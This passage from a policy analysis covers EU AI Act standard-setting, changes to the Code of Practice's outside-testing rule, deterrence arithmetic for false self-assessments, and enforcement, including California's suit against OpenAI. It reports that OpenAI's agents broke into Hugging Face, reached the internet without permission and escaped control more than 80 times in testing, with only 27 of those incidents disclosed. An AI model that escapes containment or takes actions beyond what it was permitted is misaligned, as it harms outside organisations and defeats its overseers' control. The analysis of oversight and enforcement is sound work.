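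Other groups have had some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on quality and risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

### Why the Commission wants industry there

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that develops AI. It says anyone who feels left out can ask to join through a national body.

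There is good reason to include engineers from AI companies in writing standards, since standards written without them could easily demand tests that nobody can run. This is a weaker reason to let them outnumber everyone else, because an engineer can explain how to measure a gap in shortlisting rates but has no special authority on how large a gap society should accept.

Joining is also harder than the Commission's answer suggests. National bodies charge membership fees, and one participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organisation, said civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes and the complexity of the process.

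On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman ruled on a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But it encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Disclosing members' employers would be a modest first step, and would at least settle the argument about how many of them work for industry.

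Researchers Yeung and Shaw propose a larger change. They want the Commission to take charge of politically contested standards by issuing common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do it.

The Commission has since proposed reforms to make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). More small companies would dilute the influence of the largest ones, but small companies sell AI too, and many would also like standards that are cheap and easy to meet. During the consultation in late 2025, the Commission was considering stronger voting rights for groups that represent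 society, according to KAN (2025), a German body that works on workplace safety standards.

### How the Code's rule on outside evaluators changed

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes it easier to look for signs of lobbying because its drafters published successive versions. They took comments from about 1,000 participants and held separate workshops with developers of these models. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the drafters planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models before finishing the text.

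The first draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, from November 2024, already called for outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that this went beyond the AI Act, whose preamble lets developers use "internal or independent external testing". An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, later objected to external testing on the same ground. It added that qualified assessors were scarce and that nobody had settled how to judge whether their tests were valid.

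| Text | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Developers ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and other evaluators. |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, according to the paper that objected to it |
| The paper's proposal | Optional. The Code would encourage it only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. |
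| Final Code, July 2025 | Required, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The Code's drafters did not grant the paper's main request, and outside testing stayed compulsory for most new models. They also did not let developers skip it by claiming enough expertise of their own, which would have made the need for an outside assessment depend on another self-assessment. The paper also proposed moving manipulation off the list of risks that every developer must assess, but the final Code kept it there.

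The two exceptions in the final Code resemble the paper's other conditions, which is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it. The third draft may already have had exceptions, though the paper doesn't mention any, and the drafters could have seen on their own that evaluators were scarce. Other participants may have asked for the same thing. Records of the developers' workshops and the remaining comments would be much better evidence. The paper is also unsigned, so it cannot show what any particular company wanted.

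The final Code gives developers two ways to avoid outside testing that the first draft did not. But the first draft left "sufficient" undefined, while the final Code sets conditions for evaluators' independence and the resources they must receive, so developers have less room to satisfy the rule with a token exercise.

### OpenAI's support for California's audit laws

Developers sometimes support rules on outside assessment. When California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, OpenAI published a blog post supporting both. It also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA, the software trade association, opposed the bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which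 could fragment the rules further.

On a charitable reading, OpenAI wants credible auditors because it already spends heavily on testing and wants customers to be able to distinguish it from careless competitors. Its call for mandatory national rules supports this reading, because those rules would also apply to OpenAI.

A sceptic would point out that neither California law requires OpenAI to undergo an audit. OpenAI gave up little by supporting them, and it needed goodwill seven weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. National requirements could also help OpenAI if Congress used them to replace stricter state laws. SB 813 provides for working groups that include engineers from competing companies, so OpenAI's staff might help shape the standards that auditors later apply to its models.

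Both readings may be partly right, since a company can sincerely want audits and still prefer undemanding ones. OpenAI could give better evidence of its motives by volunteering for an audit under California's rules and publishing the full list of deficiencies.

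## Whether authorities can detect and punish a false self-assessment

A developer tempted to falsify an assessment can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if an authority found out. Honesty pays when:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the false assessment

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could earn an extra €100 million by releasing a model two months early. To do so, it would have to lie and report that the model falls below a dangerous capability level. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, in this case €300 million. Lying would therefore lose the company money on average only if the chance of that fine exceeded one in three.

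That figure is hard to reach, because the authority has to choose the assessment for review, find the false statement and prove it false. If it succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 34 per cent, which is barely enough. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed €800 million. The authority may also impose less than the maximum, and a fine below €100 million would not deter this company even if punishment were certain.

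Smaller lies are much easier to deter. If the company would save only €2 million by inventing the result of a test it never ran, a 1 per cent chance of the maximum fine is enough.

### The maximum penalties

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the same maximum for developers that breach their duties on high-risk systems. In the US, the Schatz–Warner bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The table applies the calculation to the same company, assuming a gain of €100 million or $100 million.

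| Law | Maximum penalty for this company | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, breach of a developer's duties | €300 million | More than 33 per cent |
| EU AI Act, misleading a national authority about a high-risk system | €100 million (1 per cent of turnover) | Even certainty would only cancel the gain |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even certainty is not enough for a single violation |
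| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Even certainty is not enough for a single violation |
| Schatz–Warner bill (not yet law) | $250,000 per violation per day | More than 50 per cent if one violation lasts 800 days |

The lower EU maximum fine for misleading a national authority gives companies an incentive to withhold evidence. A company whose test reports reveal a breach risks a fine of 3 per cent of turnover if it hands them over, so it may decide to leave some out. The authority could fine the company for both offences, but only if it discovered the omission.

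The state penalties are too small to deter a company that would gain $100 million by lying, so deterrence has to come from lawsuits by victims, court orders or the loss of customers. Making the company surrender its profits has limited effect, because it only returns the company to where it would have been without the lie. If California took the whole $100 million and added a $1 million penalty, the company would still expect to profit from lying unless the chance of punishment exceeded 99 per cent.

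An order to stop selling a model could cost the company far more than a fine. If it earns a quarter of its €10 billion annual revenue in the EU, three months off the European market would cost it €625 million. But an authority may hesitate to give such an order once hospitals and banks depend on the model.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its powers come from four articles of the Act, which 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai:

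- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, which can include withdrawing the model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Authorities can fine a developer for refusing to answer questions, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so a developer cannot protect a false assessment by staying silent. Their power to evaluate models is the most direct check on test results. If a developer reported that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, but the model solved 25 when officials ran the same test, the developer would have to explain the difference.

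The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. A company may discuss a weak test more openly with an adviser than with a prosecutor. But a developer that expects a chance to correct its report before any fine risks little by submitting a flattering version first.

The office also needs enough people to read the reports and run the tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission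 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists model testing among the adviser's subjects.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives 1 September, the day Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The later date is probably when the news became public. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he was well placed to know when the requests went out.

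GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* confirms that more than 30 companies received requests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

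Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine or any other outcome.

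Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that the test was outside the AI Office's reach. The office could reply that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the EU could punish a false report about a product but might be unable to act on a containment failure in the laboratory, where some of the most dangerous models are.

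A questionnaire to 30 companies is unlikely to expose a company that lies carefully, but it puts each company's answers on record. The AI Office can later compare those answers with a whistleblower's documents or its own tests, and a misleading answer is itself an offence.

### National authorities and high-risk systems

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, when the duties for those systems begin in December 2027. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up single contact points for market supervision, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs, according to a European Parliament briefing. Some of the others may already have had officials at work, and the postponement of the high-risk duties has given them all more time. But national authorities have shared responsibility since August 2026 for enforcing the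 Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, so a state without a working authority already has a gap in enforcement.

The number of contact points also does not show how many inspectors each state has or whether they can test a model. The European Commission warned in August that enforcement would depend on states giving their authorities enough resources.

An authority's staffing limits how many false assessments it can punish. Suppose an authority has ten inspectors who can each review 25 technical files a year, and companies sell 5,000 high-risk systems in its country. The inspectors can review 5 per cent of the files each year. If they recognise half of the false assessments they read, and can prove every one, a dishonest company faces a 2.5 per cent chance of punishment each year.

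For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts in Article 99. A company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or €300,000. Its expected fine would be €7,500 a year, which is probably less than the cost of a thorough bias test.

The real chance could be higher, because a sensible authority would follow up complaints and suspicious advertising instead of choosing files at random. A tool sold in every member state could also be checked by 27 authorities. If each had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of catching the company, the combined chance would be about half. But authorities have good reason to avoid duplicating one another's work, so their checks are unlikely to be that independent. Inspectors can also miss problems in the documents they read, as New York City's did with its bias audits.

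Wrong classification is harder still to punish. If a developer has exempted a listed system that is high-risk, Article 80 lets an authority order the developer to comply. It also provides for a fine if the developer misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. An authority would therefore need evidence of the developer's purpose, and a developer that had persuaded itself that the exemption applied might face only an order to comply.

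### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state seek an end to conduct that endangers the community. The cover does not cite SB 53, but the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of other statutes.

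Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own safety statements against it. It alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

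Published promises are thus useful evidence even when no AI law sets a standard for them. This could encourage companies to promise less, but the state could still bring a nuisance claim against a developer that had published nothing about safety, because its nuisance claim against OpenAI rests on the danger the company allegedly created.

The civil penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit names two OpenAI entities, so a court would have to find 20,000 violations by each to reach $100 million. California's other demands matter more, because it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under court orders. A judge who restricted how OpenAI tests its agents could slow the company's research, which might worry it more than the fines.

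The investigation also produced some evidence of how much companies leave out of their public reports. In response to official questions, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

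Even so, Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the known incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If that is true, an authority with the power to compel answers still depended on the developer's cooperation to learn what had happened. Bonta's office has been trying to build its own expertise, and in 2025 it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

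Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Such suits do not depend on an attorney general's priorities or budget, but private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners.

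An earlier dispute under SB 53 shows that a possible violation can be easier to spot than to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity (Fortune (2026)). The group could make the accusation by comparing public documents, but the dispute then became about whether the framework required extra safeguards for that model (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026)).

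### How authorities learn of a problem

After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, also criticised Europe's "silence" about the attack, according to Tech Policy Press.

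Benifei may have been wrong about how the EU learned of the break-in, because Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. That depends on whether OpenAI sent the notification before it published its blog post. OpenAI published the post within about two days of tracing the attack to its own agents, and the Code of Practice gives developers at least that long to report a serious incident, so a developer can follow the reporting rules and still tell the public before the regulator. Either way, the EU depended on OpenAI to come forward, which was Benifei's underlying objection.

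The AI Office has since opened two channels for complaints. One lets anyone report a breach involving an AI system the office supervises, and the other is for companies that build products on someone else's model. PPC Land points out that neither is anonymous. The channels could help if a customer notices that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but customers cannot see the developer's internal tests.

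A separate whistleblower tool is better suited to hidden evidence, because employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously. The Commission launched it in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), about six months before OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An employee could have warned the AI Office when that happened. But the tool did not ensure that the EU could prevent the attack, and staff can't report a warning sign they don't recognise.

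Employees in California also take a risk if they report to EU regulators, because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to a foreign regulator. Anonymity offers some protection, but a manager may easily guess the source if only five people saw the reported test result.

The AI Office could rely less on volunteers by using Article 91 to ask every developer of a model with systemic risk for a regular list of its containment failures. If the testing exemption did not block such a request, a company that left out 50 incidents would risk a fine for the omission, and officials would not first have to prove that any of them had been dangerous.
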